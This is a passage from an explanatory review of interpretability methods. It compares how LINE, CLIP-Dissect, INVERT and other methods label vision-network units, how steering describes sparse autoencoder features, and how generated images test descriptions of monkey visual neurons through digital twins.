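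The mean also favours narrow descriptions, just as MAD ranks "dog" above "pet" for a unit that responds more to dogs than to cats. A summary that covers several concepts usually scores lower than the best of them. In an example from the paper's first version, the search moved from "thresher" (0.90) to "gatherer" (1.33), while the summary, "farming", scored 0.52. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that images of farming contain too many other things.

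In a longer test in that version, the summary step produced the winning concept more often than any other step. But in the dozens of examples printed in the revised version, the winning concept never comes from the summary step.

### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

The revised paper follows the search for one unit in the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The scoreboard started with "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35), followed by six weaker entries such as "beer glass" and "chocolate sauce". The search then went as follows:

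| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" scored far higher than any of the starting labels, so the search found something that ImageNet's class names had missed. Llama suggested it after reasoning that pool tables, dumbbells and barbells are all exercise equipment that uses weights, which is not true of pool tables. The faulty reasoning did no harm because LINE scores the guesses and needs only one good one in ten.

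Three of the ten rounds were wasted on concepts already on the scoreboard. The list of forbidden concepts contains only Llama's own proposals, so Llama can still propose a starting label.

The final description also doesn't account for the pool tables, although they scored higher than dumbbells. The unit may respond to two different things, or to something that gyms and games rooms share. Llama combined the two as "table-based exercise", but few real things fit that description. It never proposed a kind of room, even though the network was trained to recognise places.

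Five images are also a small sample, so each score is noisy, and choosing the highest of about ten scores favours concepts whose images happened to score well. LINE always generates the same images for the same concept, so its scores are repeatable, but running the search again won't show whether a concept scored highest by chance.

### CoSy scores on six networks

Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy to compare LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on 100 units in each of six networks. One of them was DINOv3, a recent vision transformer trained without labels. The table shows the best result that any of the three older methods achieved on each network, and INVERT's results separately:

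| Network | AUC, LINE | AUC, best older method | AUC, INVERT | MAD, LINE | MAD, best older method | MAD, INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 4.76 | 3.42 | 2.16 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 3.77 | 3.63 | 1.85 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 5.28 | 3.56 | 2.81 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 4.27 | 3.69 | 2.04 |
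| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2.12 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 2.05 | 1.12 | 0.95 |

Over all six networks, the average AUC is 0.95 for LINE, 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. LINE's lead is largest on the two transformers. In a test that compared the methods unit by unit, LINE's advantage was statistically significant everywhere except in MAD against CLIP-Dissect on the Places365 ResNet-18 (p = 0.15).

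### Why the older methods scored lower than before

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both did worse here than in Kopf and colleagues' 2024 benchmark. CLIP-Dissect is slightly ahead on average here, by about two standard errors. Its average AUC was also 0.01 higher in the 2024 benchmark, although INVERT had the higher AUC on four of the six networks.

Part of the drop comes from a change to CLIP-Dissect's word list. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the class names that Kopf and colleagues had added, so that each method would be tested with its default vocabulary. They regard this as fairer, but LINE starts from the ImageNet class names, so on the ImageNet networks it could return an exact class name that was missing from CLIP-Dissect's list.

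INVERT's drop is harder to explain. Its AUC fell on all four networks that both studies tested:

| Network | INVERT's AUC, 2024 | INVERT's AUC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.94 | 0.84 |

On the Places365 network, INVERT now had to describe units with ImageNet's labels, which mostly name objects and animals rather than scenes. That doesn't explain INVERT's results on the ImageNet networks, where it reportedly chose from the same 1,000 class names as before.

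The printed examples suggest that ImageNet class names were not available to INVERT. Its labels include "leporid" (the family of rabbits and hares), "white goods" and "anseriform bird", which are broader groups and not ImageNet classes. For one ResNet-50 unit, LINE returned the class name "weimaraner", a breed of dog, with an AUC of 0.99, while INVERT returned "retriever", with an AUC of 0.68. INVERT looks for the label with the highest AUC, so it should have found "weimaraner" if that name had been available.

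One possible cause is INVERT's setting for the minimum share of photographs a label must cover. Any minimum above 0.1% would exclude every individual ImageNet class and leave only the broader groups. If something like this happened, the new results understate how well INVERT can do and are weak evidence of how it compares with CLIP-Dissect.

### Why Describe-and-Dissect came last

Describe-and-Dissect's last-place finish is more surprising, because crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study clearly preferred its descriptions to CLIP-Dissect's. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the result to the method's use of cropped images. They argue that crops are often hard to interpret, so the captioner describes them vaguely and the final description becomes too broad, as in "diverse subjects showcase". They point out that FALCON, which also uses crops, did badly in CoSy too.

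The comparison with FALCON is weak evidence. FALCON uses only crops, while Describe-and-Dissect adds them to the whole photographs, and FALCON's poor result could have other causes. Running Describe-and-Dissect with and without crops would test the explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report this.

A software bug contributed to Describe-and-Dissect's low average. Zaigrajew and colleagues found an error in how its code crops images for vision transformers, so its results on ViT-B/16 and DINOv3 are unreliable. They don't expect a corrected version to catch up with LINE, and the results on convolutional networks support that view. In the paper's first version, which tested 30 units per network, Describe-and-Dissect had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76 on three convolutional networks, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for CLIP-Dissect.

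The difference between the two kinds of test probably explains more. A broad description can fit all the top-activating images that Bai and colleagues' raters saw, but it scores lower on CoSy. If only half of the images generated from it show what the unit responds to, its AUC falls to about 0.75, close to Describe-and-Dissect's average.

Oikarinen and colleagues suspect the opposite fault, that the descriptions are too specific, but that is unlikely to explain a low CoSy score. The score may also be low because SDXL draws some phrases badly. CoSy prompts it for a close-up, which suits a single object better than a description such as "colorful festive settings".

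### What the search adds to the starting labels

To find out how much the search contributes, Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested a version of LINE that skips it and returns the best starting label. The table gives averages over all six networks and includes variants that combine three concepts in one description. The last column is the correlation between the unit's activations and SigLIP's estimate of how well each photograph fits the description.

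| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, searching with FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| Best starting label, no search | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE, three concepts | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |
| INVERT, three concepts | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.051 |
| Best older method, one concept | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.041 |

The starting labels alone have an AUC of 0.90, so they account for more than half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect. Producing them requires only the unit's activations on labelled photographs, without a language model or generated images.

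The search raises the average AUC by another 0.05. It supplies the final label for only about 25% of units, and the rest keep an ImageNet class name. If the whole gain comes from that quarter, those units gain about 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 on average. In the first version, the search supplied 38% of the labels on Places365 networks and 22% on ImageNet networks. The difference makes sense because ImageNet's class names are a worse fit for networks trained on scenes.

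The search only partly makes up for a poor starting list. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only a random 10% of the class names, the search supplied up to 58% of the labels. The AUC fell by at most 0.06, which they take as a sign that LINE is robust. But AUC is less sensitive here than MAD, which fell on average from 3.78 to 2.64. That is slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 2.74 in the main comparison, though that comparison covered different units.

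LINE's search is also slow, taking about seven minutes per unit on the Places365 ResNet-50 with modern data-centre graphics cards. At that rate, the 2,048 units in the last block would take about 234 hours, nearly as long as MAIA takes and far longer than CLIP-Dissect's five minutes. In a timed run on 50 units of a ResNet-50, generating images took 88% of the computing time and generating proposals with Llama took 8%.

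### Searching and grading with the same generator

LINE and CoSy both use SDXL, so LINE can benefit from SDXL's biases. Suppose a concept's mean activation in LINE's search is c + q + e, where c is the effect of the concept itself, q is the effect of other things SDXL tends to add to pictures of it, and e is chance variation in the five images. If SDXL usually draws weightlifting in a room with mirrors and a unit responds to mirrors, q is positive for weightlifting.

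Choosing the concept with the highest score favours high values of all three. CoSy's new images remove the advantage from e, because their chance variation is different, but they leave the advantage from q, because the same generator adds mirrors again. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose their descriptions without generated images, so they have no such advantage.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by running LINE's search with FLUX.1, a newer generator from a different company, while CoSy still used SDXL. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its average MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. Both remain above the averages of all three older methods, so a shared generator can't account for most of LINE's lead. On the Places365 ResNet-18, however, the MAD fell to 3.51, below the best older method's 3.63.

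The effect looks larger relative to the gain from searching. The search improves on the starting labels by 0.05 in AUC and 0.70 in MAD with SDXL, and by 0.03 and 0.40 with FLUX.1, so about 40% of the gain disappears when FLUX.1 replaces SDXL.

That figure is only a rough estimate of the bias, because FLUX.1 could also be better or worse than SDXL at guiding the search. In a separate test on 100 units, the two generators led to winning concepts with similar activations (p = 0.80), which suggests that neither guides the search much better. Grading every method's descriptions with FLUX.1 images would be a cleaner test of the bias, since the descriptions would stay the same.

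The choice of generator also affects the wording. In the first version, changing the generator gave a different winning concept for 24 of 30 units. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the alternatives as consistent in meaning, such as "bookshop" and "bookcase". That difference could matter for a network that recognises places, because a bookshop is a place and a bookcase is furniture.

### A check without generated images

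The correlation with SigLIP's estimates uses only real photographs. The paper prints these correlations in units of 0.1, so its figure of 0.47 for LINE means 0.047, which accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activation.

LINE is still ahead on average, by 0.047 to 0.041 for the best older method. The difference is about two standard errors, and it varies between networks:

| Network | LINE | Best starting label, no search | Best older method |
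|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.024 |

On both Places365 networks, one of the older methods did better than LINE, even though LINE had higher CoSy scores there. If we take the best older method on each of the six networks, the average correlation is 0.047, the same as LINE's.

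The search also adds almost nothing by this measure, raising the average from 0.045 to 0.047. It seems to help on the Places365 networks, but on three of the other four, the starting label did slightly better than the search's result. The search improves the score it optimises much more than it improves how well the description predicts activations on real photographs.

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this. They designed LINE's score to match CoSy's, found that CoSy's scores were only weakly related to the correlation, and suggest that future versions could aim for metrics like those Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. The relation is probably weak because the search favours narrow descriptions, which CoSy hardly penalises.

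Joining the three best concepts on the scoreboard into one description raised LINE's AUC by only 0.01 but its correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, which supports this explanation. INVERT with three concepts also reached a correlation of 0.051, slightly higher than LINE with one. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not make the longer descriptions their main method because these can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

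The correlations can't be compared with those in other papers. For INVERT on the last block of the ImageNet ResNet-50, Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.048, while Oikarinen and colleagues found 0.187 with the same version of SigLIP and the same photographs. INVERT's broader labels may explain some of the gap. The two teams may also have processed SigLIP's output differently. Oikarinen and colleagues used it as a probability that the concept is present, which is close to zero for most photographs. If Zaigrajew and colleagues used raw similarity instead, its variation among photographs that don't show the concept would add noise and lower the correlation.

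Another check starts from real photographs that strongly activate a unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the described object and measured the unit's activation again. Removing a carousel or a necklace, for example, often reduced the activation to almost zero. This is good evidence that the object matters in those photographs. However, the editor sometimes left the object in place, changed other things, or changed the image's resolution, which could lower the activation by itself. Removing an unrelated object from the same photographs would show how much of the drop the editing itself causes.

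### Units with several meanings

LINE returns one concept, and its search tends to stay close to the highest-scoring concepts because the prompt asks for related ones. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, LINE may find only one. For the "weimaraner" unit, for example, the runner-up was "dial telephone", which scored 2.71 compared with 3.18 for the dog. Both scores are higher than the unit's activation on 99% of photographs, so the unit apparently responds strongly to both. LINE's description leaves out the telephones and still has an AUC of 0.99. The summary step, meant to find what the best concepts had in common, produced "canine", which scored only 0.87.

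Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest running the search again while telling Llama and the image generator to avoid the concepts already found. They also recommend that anyone auditing a network report the whole scoreboard instead of only the winner. The telephones would appear on the scoreboard here, but only because "dial telephone" is an ImageNet class, so LINE scored it at the start. A second meaning missing from the class names would appear only if Llama proposed it.

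## Scoring descriptions of sparse autoencoder features

A neuron that responds to both weimaraners and telephones has no good short description, so researchers increasingly describe sparse autoencoder features instead. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) describes thousands of these features and scores the descriptions with generated images. The scores disagree with a second measure, which checks whether a description picks out the right part of a photograph.

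### Why features replace neurons

A common explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It takes the vector z that the network computes at one image patch and turns it into a longer list of feature activations:

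f(z) = TopK(z × W_enc + b_enc)

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector from the few entries that remain:

reconstruction = f(z) × W_dec + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to bring the reconstruction close to z. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. An experimenter can read a feature's activation from f(z) and can insert the feature into the network by adding its row to z.

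Ferrando and colleagues studied the vision encoders of two vision-language models, Google's Gemma 3 and the open model InternVL3-14B. The encoder in such a model turns an image into vectors that the language model can use to answer questions about the image. The researchers trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on ImageNet photographs, allowing 25 active features per patch.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that sparse autoencoder features are much more likely than neurons to respond to only one kind of thing. However, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that the first paper's measure of this, averaged over all features, hardly differed between trained autoencoders and an untrained one. They note that the measure was not designed to rate whole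 autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features, or merge concepts that often occur together into one feature. A general feature can also fail to activate on examples that a more specific feature covers. For example, a dog feature might stay at zero on huskies because there is a separate husky feature. The description "dog" would then be nearly right, but generated pictures of huskies would lower its score.

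### Three sources of descriptions

The first source is the five photographs with the highest mean activation over all patches. The vision-language model describes what they have in common. One version masks every patch where the feature is inactive, while the other marks the active patches with a heatmap and leaves the rest visible.

The second source, steering, uses a plain white image instead of photographs of the concept. The experimenter gives the model this image and adds the feature's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, at every position in the chosen layer. The language model then describes the "highlighted element" as if it were in the image. Ferrando and colleagues chose the strength using 500 features set aside for tuning it. Steering needs only one short run of the model per feature, whereas finding top-activating images requires first running a whole collection of images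 through the encoder.

The third source combines the two by adding the feature's direction while the model views the five photographs. All the prompts favour "a more general interpretation", which may bias every method towards broad descriptions.

### Two scores and rare activation

Ferrando and colleagues generate images from each description with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their first score is the feature's mean activation on these images. The second is the AUC for separating these images from an equal number of random ImageNet test photographs. The paper doesn't give the number of images.

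Unlike CoSy's MAD, the mean activation doesn't subtract a control mean or divide by a control standard deviation, so it doesn't favour features that respond to rare things. Suppose a feature outputs 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and 40% of the generated images activate it. Its mean activation is 0.40 regardless of how often ordinary photographs activate it, but its MAD is 1.0 if 10% of them do and 12.6 if 0.1% do. Like the averages in MAIA's test, though, mean activation depends on each unit's scale, so a fixed threshold penalises features with small activations. In a later step, Ferrando and colleagues discard features whose best description scores below 0.3. A feature whose activation never reaches 0.3 would fail even with a perfect description.

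For a rare feature, nearly all the random photographs may have an activation of exactly zero. If they all do, and ties count as half, then

AUC = 0.5 + q/2

where q is the share of generated images that activate the feature at all. The strength of the activation then makes no difference. An AUC of 0.675 would mean that 35% of the generated images activate the feature, and 0.788 would mean 58%. Rarity also makes AUC almost blind to narrow descriptions, as Oikarinen and colleagues found with their Missing Labels test.

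How common exact zeros are depends on the encoder. InternVL3 divides an image into 256 patches with up to 25 active features each, so at most 6,400 of the 8,192 features can be active in an image and at least 1,792 are zero. Gemma 3 has 4,096 patches and up to 102,400 active entries per image, so a feature could be active in at least one patch of most photographs. Even one such patch gives the photograph a higher activation than a generated image where the feature is exactly zero.

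The paper doesn't specify how it treats ties. It also doesn't make clear whether it averages the AUC over features or computes a single AUC from all their activations pooled together. Pooling would compare one feature's response to a generated image with another feature's response to a photograph, so differences in scale between features would also affect the AUC.

### The results

Ferrando and colleagues also measured segmentation overlap. For each feature, they took the five test photographs with the highest activation and had SAM 2, a segmentation model, outline whatever the description named. They compared the outline with the patches where the feature was active, using intersection over union. These are the results for the middle layer of each encoder:

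| Source of description | Gemma 3, AUC | Gemma 3, mean activation | Gemma 3, overlap | InternVL3, AUC | InternVL3, mean activation | InternVL3, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.211 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.220 |
| Top images, masked | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.211 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.224 |
| Both, masked | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.216 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.228 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.198 | 0.775 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
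| Both, heatmap | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.203 |

Adding steering to the top images improved both generated-image scores in every comparison. With masked images on Gemma 3, steering raised the AUC by 0.065 and the mean activation by 40%. Replacing the masks with heatmaps, without steering, raised Gemma 3's AUC by a similar amount, 0.068.

Steering alone had the lowest AUC on both encoders. It did better in a later layer of Gemma 3, where its AUC of 0.773 was close to the 0.782 for masked top images.

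### Why overlap and AUC disagree

On Gemma 3, steering tied with masked top images on overlap and scored higher than heatmaps, but it had a lower AUC than both. The rankings by overlap and AUC differed most in the later layer, where the combined method with heatmaps had the highest AUC of the five methods (0.908) and the lowest overlap (0.183).

A description that is too broad can have a high overlap but a low AUC, because the two measures use different images. Overlap uses only photographs that already activate the feature strongly, so it tests whether the description identifies the right part of them, not whether the described thing activates the feature elsewhere. Suppose a feature responds to branches with berries and the description is "branches". In the top photographs, SAM 2 outlines the right branches and the overlap is high. But Stable Diffusion will draw many branches without berries,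 which don't activate the feature, and this lowers the AUC.

The image generator may add to the gap. Steering produced more descriptions of low-level properties, such as a blurred background "creating a sense of depth and indistinctness". SAM 2 may be able to outline a blurred background in a photograph, but Stable Diffusion has to generate a foreground that the description doesn't specify. Ferrando and colleagues don't test how much of steering's low AUC comes from images generated from such descriptions.

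Overlap also has little room to separate good descriptions from bad ones. In a control experiment on 1,000 Gemma 3 features, the researchers replaced the feature's direction with a random vector of the same length, or with the direction of another feature chosen at random:

| Direction added to the blank image | AUC | Mean activation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.204 |
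| Random vector | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.149 |
| Another feature's | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.138 |

Descriptions from random vectors reach almost three-quarters of the overlap of the real ones, but their mean activation is about 98% lower. The drop in activation is strong evidence that steering descriptions contain information about the particular feature.

If ties were common and counted as losses, the control AUCs for unrelated descriptions would be near zero, so either ties are rare on Gemma 3 or they count as half. The control AUCs are below 0.5, perhaps because an ordinary photograph contains more different things than a generated picture of one subject, and so has more chances to activate a feature.

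Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, also found overlap insensitive. It stayed between 0.232 and 0.248 when they varied the evidence used to explain features of bird photographs. They preferred a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra sees the explanation and two similar photographs, and predicts which one activates the feature more, where chance is 50%. On one set of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time when the explanation consisted of top-activating images, and 73.0% when it also included images with low activations. The test avoids the image generator's mistakes because it uses only real photographs, but most of the explanations tested were sets of images rather than text.

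Measures in this field often disagree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset, and found that most pairs of standard measures were at best moderately correlated. They rated whole autoencoders, not competing descriptions of one feature, so their results don't show which of Ferrando and colleagues' measures to trust.

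### Larger language models

Descriptions produced by steering improved on both generated-image scores as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3's vision encoder stays fixed while the language model trains, so the features were the same and the improvement came from the larger language models. Three sizes from one family are limited evidence that the trend will continue.

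Without steering, the 4B and 12B models correctly described the blank image as white space, but the 27B model described it as a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". If the added direction is too weak, the 27B model's description may therefore reflect its default response to a blank image rather than the feature. The random-vector control shows that this doesn't explain the average result, but it could still affect descriptions of individual features.

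### Background features described as animals

Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap between steering and top images. Steering often produced an accurate description of the background, while the top images led to a description of an animal in front of it. They call this contextual bias. For one feature, the top images produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", and steering produced "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

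Gemma 3 27B sorted the descriptions into background, animal and other. The table counts features that steering described as background and another method described as an animal:

| Source of description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top images, masked | 23 (7.7%) | 19 (6.3%) |
| Both, masked | 12 (4.0%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| Top images, heatmap | 125 (41.7%) | 125 (41.7%) |
| Both, heatmap | 116 (38.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

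The paper reports 47.7% for heatmaps on Gemma 3, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%. These percentages don't estimate how common the bias is among all features, because the researchers selected the 300 for their large disagreements. Steering also can't make this mistake here, because the count includes only features that it labeled as background.

Masking the photographs prevented far more of these errors than steering did. On Gemma 3, masking removed 102 of the 125 errors, while adding steering to the heatmaps removed nine. This is probably because a mask hides the bird, while a heatmap leaves it visible.

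Scoring with generated images would probably miss many of these errors, as with the spider and its web, because Stable Diffusion also draws the branches when the prompt is "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Even the shorter description "bird" could score well. If half the generated birds sit on branches and every random photograph has an activation of zero, the AUC is 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75, which is higher than steering's average. On Gemma 3, heatmaps produced more animal descriptions and higher AUCs, but this is weak evidence that AUC fails to detect the bias, because the 125 known cases are under 2% of the roughly 7,700 features that were ever active, too few to move the average much.

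Segmentation overlap is better at catching this mistake, because SAM 2 outlines the bird while the feature is active on the branches.

Generated images could also catch this mistake if the experimenter included birds in open sky and branches without birds. The experimenter could instead edit real photographs, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did to check LINE's descriptions. Klotz and colleagues built pairs of photographs by using an image editor, Flux2, to remove one kind of object while keeping the rest of the scene. They checked each removal with a classifier, then inspected the remaining pairs by hand. They used the pairs to test whether features matched to labels such as "umbrella" switch off when the umbrella is removed. For the branch feature, removing the bird should leave the activation about the same, which would show that "bird" is wrong.

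## Testing descriptions of monkey visual neurons on a model of the cortex

A living neuron also produces one number per image, its firing rate, so generated images can test a description of it too. But an experimenter has time to show a monkey only several thousand images in a session. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) instead tested descriptions on digital twins, which are networks that predict how particular recorded neurons respond to any image. They did not show the generated images to any monkeys. Images generated from descriptions of what excites a neuron nearly always excited the simulated neuron in the twin. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked just as often in the brain area V4, but for only a little over half of the neurons in V1.

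### From recordings to digital twins

V1 is the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and its neurons respond to simple features such as edges at particular angles. V4 lies further along the same pathway, and its neurons respond to combinations of shape, texture and colour. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings used to build the twins, which cover 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two macaque monkeys for each area. The monkeys looked at a fixed spot while photographs appeared for 120 milliseconds each.

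A twin passes an image through part of a network already trained to classify photographs. A small extra part, fitted separately for each neuron, turns the output into a predicted response. The V4 neurons share a ResNet-50 that stays fixed. The V1 neurons share an early layer of another convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which the researchers adjusted to fit the recordings.

Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons whose average recorded responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with the twin's predictions. This left 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. Only 52% of the recorded V4 neurons were kept, and the rest may also be harder to describe.

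### Writing the descriptions from captions

In the first stage, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a paragraph-long caption for each ImageNet photograph, detailed enough for someone to recreate the picture. To check the captions, the researchers gave them to an image generator, Imagen 4.0. The generated images resembled the original photographs more than they resembled random ones. The method uses captions because vision-language models have trouble comparing many images at once, especially when the images share only an angle or a contour.

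In the second stage, the twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs adjusted to the same overall contrast. Gemini receives the captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted response and writes a one-paragraph description of what excites the neuron. The description covers the size, position and colour of the feature, and what can change without affecting the response. Gemini is instructed to use visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye". Such a description specifies more of the image for the generator than a phrase like MILAN's "white areas" does.

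For most neurons, Gemini also describes what the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted response have in common. This makes sense only for a neuron that fires at a noticeable rate without any stimulus, since a silent neuron's firing rate can't fall. Lad and colleagues picked suitable neurons by their skewness, a measure of how lopsided a neuron's responses are. Skewness is high for a neuron that is almost silent for most photographs and fires strongly at a few. The researchers had Gemini write suppressing descriptions for the neurons with a skewness below 2, 343 of the 438 in V1 and 166 of the 205 in V4.

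### Scoring the generated images

In the third stage, Gemini turns each description into 15 varied prompts, and Imagen makes one image from each. A program then tries rotating each image by any angle, shifting it by up to 1.5% and resizing it by up to 10%. It keeps the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest if the description is of what suppresses the neuron.

The score is the percentile of that response among the responses to the 1.2 million photographs. It is closely related to CoSy's AUC, which is the average of these percentiles over all the generated images, divided by 100. As a control, the researchers ran the same search over rotations, shifts and sizes on random photographs.

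The table shows the share of neurons for which the images reached the most extreme 10%, 5% and 1% of responses. Each cell gives the share for generated images first, then for random photographs.

| Area and description | Neurons | Extreme 10% | Extreme 5% | Extreme 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 205 | 99.5% / 33.2% | 96.1% / 8.8% | 84.4% / 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | 99.4% / 45.2% | 97.6% / 13.3% | 78.9% / 0.0% |
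| V1, exciting | 438 | 98.4% / 43.1% | 96.1% / 8.1% | 80.6% / 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | 59.5% / 43.8% | 56.6% / 23.5% | 47.8% / 4.0% |

The synthetic look of the images can't explain the V4 results. If it raised the twin's responses, the images meant to suppress them would have failed, because Imagen made those too. The two sets of images control for each other, much as MAIA's predicted and neutral images do.

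About 60,000 of the photographs are above the 95th-percentile threshold and 12,000 are above the 99th, but Gemini wrote the description from only the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that a generated image can pass and still excite the neuron much less than those 15 photographs do.

### One good image or a typical one

The paper is unclear about how it combines the 15 images into a score for each neuron. Its results table refers to the best image for each neuron, but a figure reports median percentiles. A random photograph is above the 95th percentile 5% of the time, so the best of 15 is above it 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54% of the time, even without any rotation. The control results are about 8%, which is far too low for the best of 15 and looks more like medians over several photographs.

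If the figures for generated images are also medians, the comparison is fair and the result is strong, because for 96% of V4 neurons, at least half of the generated images excite the neuron more than 95% of photographs do. If the figures are for the best image, the control is too easy to beat, and one lucky image can give a description a high score. For example, one image at the 95th percentile and 14 at the 50th have an AUC of only 0.53.

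The V1 result for suppressing images suggests that the scores are medians rather than the best of 15 images. The most suppressing of 15 random photographs would reach the lowest 10% for 79% of neurons, above the 59.5% that the descriptions achieved. The code would show which measure was used, but the project page lists it as "coming soon".

### Angles and other neurons' images

Lad and colleagues rotate the images because the image generator has no information about a neuron's preferred angle. But a V1 neuron's response depends heavily on angle. Since the search tries every angle, a description of horizontal edges scores as well as one of vertical edges. The 96.1% in V1 is therefore little evidence that the descriptions get the angle right.

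The researchers regard V1 as a check on their method because Gemini's descriptions of V1 neurons mention the properties, including orientation, that decades of recordings have established. A stricter check would compare the angle in each description with the neuron's measured preferred angle.

Random photographs are also an easy comparison to beat. Karantzas and colleagues found that the photographs that most excite one neuron often strongly excite others in the same area, so an image generated for one V4 neuron might pass the test for many of its neighbours. Testing each neuron on images generated from other neurons' descriptions would show how specific the descriptions are, much as the sibling test does for concepts, but the paper doesn't report percentages for such a test.

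The paper does report a related analysis of the whole population. For every pair of neurons, the researchers measured how similarly the population responded to the two neurons' top photographs. They then did the same with the images generated from the two neurons' descriptions. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1, compared with about zero by chance. So although generated images excite V1 neurons as reliably as V4 neurons, they preserve less of what distinguishes one V1 neuron from another.

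### What a suppressing description adds

A description of what excites a neuron predicts high responses to some images, but not how the neuron responds to the rest. Suppose two V4 neurons both respond to eye-like circles, but stripes suppress one and red surfaces suppress the other. A test of the preferred concept alone would give both neurons the same description and the same score. Descriptions of what suppresses each neuron distinguish the two, and can be wrong even if the description of what excites them is right. Pictures of stripes have to push the first neuron's response below its response to nearly all photographs, so it isn't enough for them to merely not look like an eye.

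V4 neurons seem to differ in this way. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Tale of Two Tails* that neurons with similar preferred features usually have different suppressing features. They also had people guess which of two images would produce the larger response in a model of a V4 neuron. People guessed best after seeing examples of both exciting and suppressing images. After seeing only exciting images, they did about as well as with no examples.

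For units of ResNet-50, by contrast, people who saw only exciting images did as well as those who saw both kinds. Many units in such networks output zero whenever their input is below a threshold, so they have no resting activity to suppress. A description of what suppresses a unit would probably add little for the ResNet channels that CoSy tests. It could be more useful for units whose activations can be negative, as in some vision transformers.

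Two correct descriptions can still leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained, because they cover only the extremes of its responses. Karantzas and colleagues measured how similar about 200,000 images were to each neuron's most exciting and most suppressing images. In V4 neurons with a skewness below 2, these two similarities explained an average of 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4% for similarities to random images. The analysis didn't use the text descriptions, so it doesn't show how much they would explain.

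### Why suppression failed in V1

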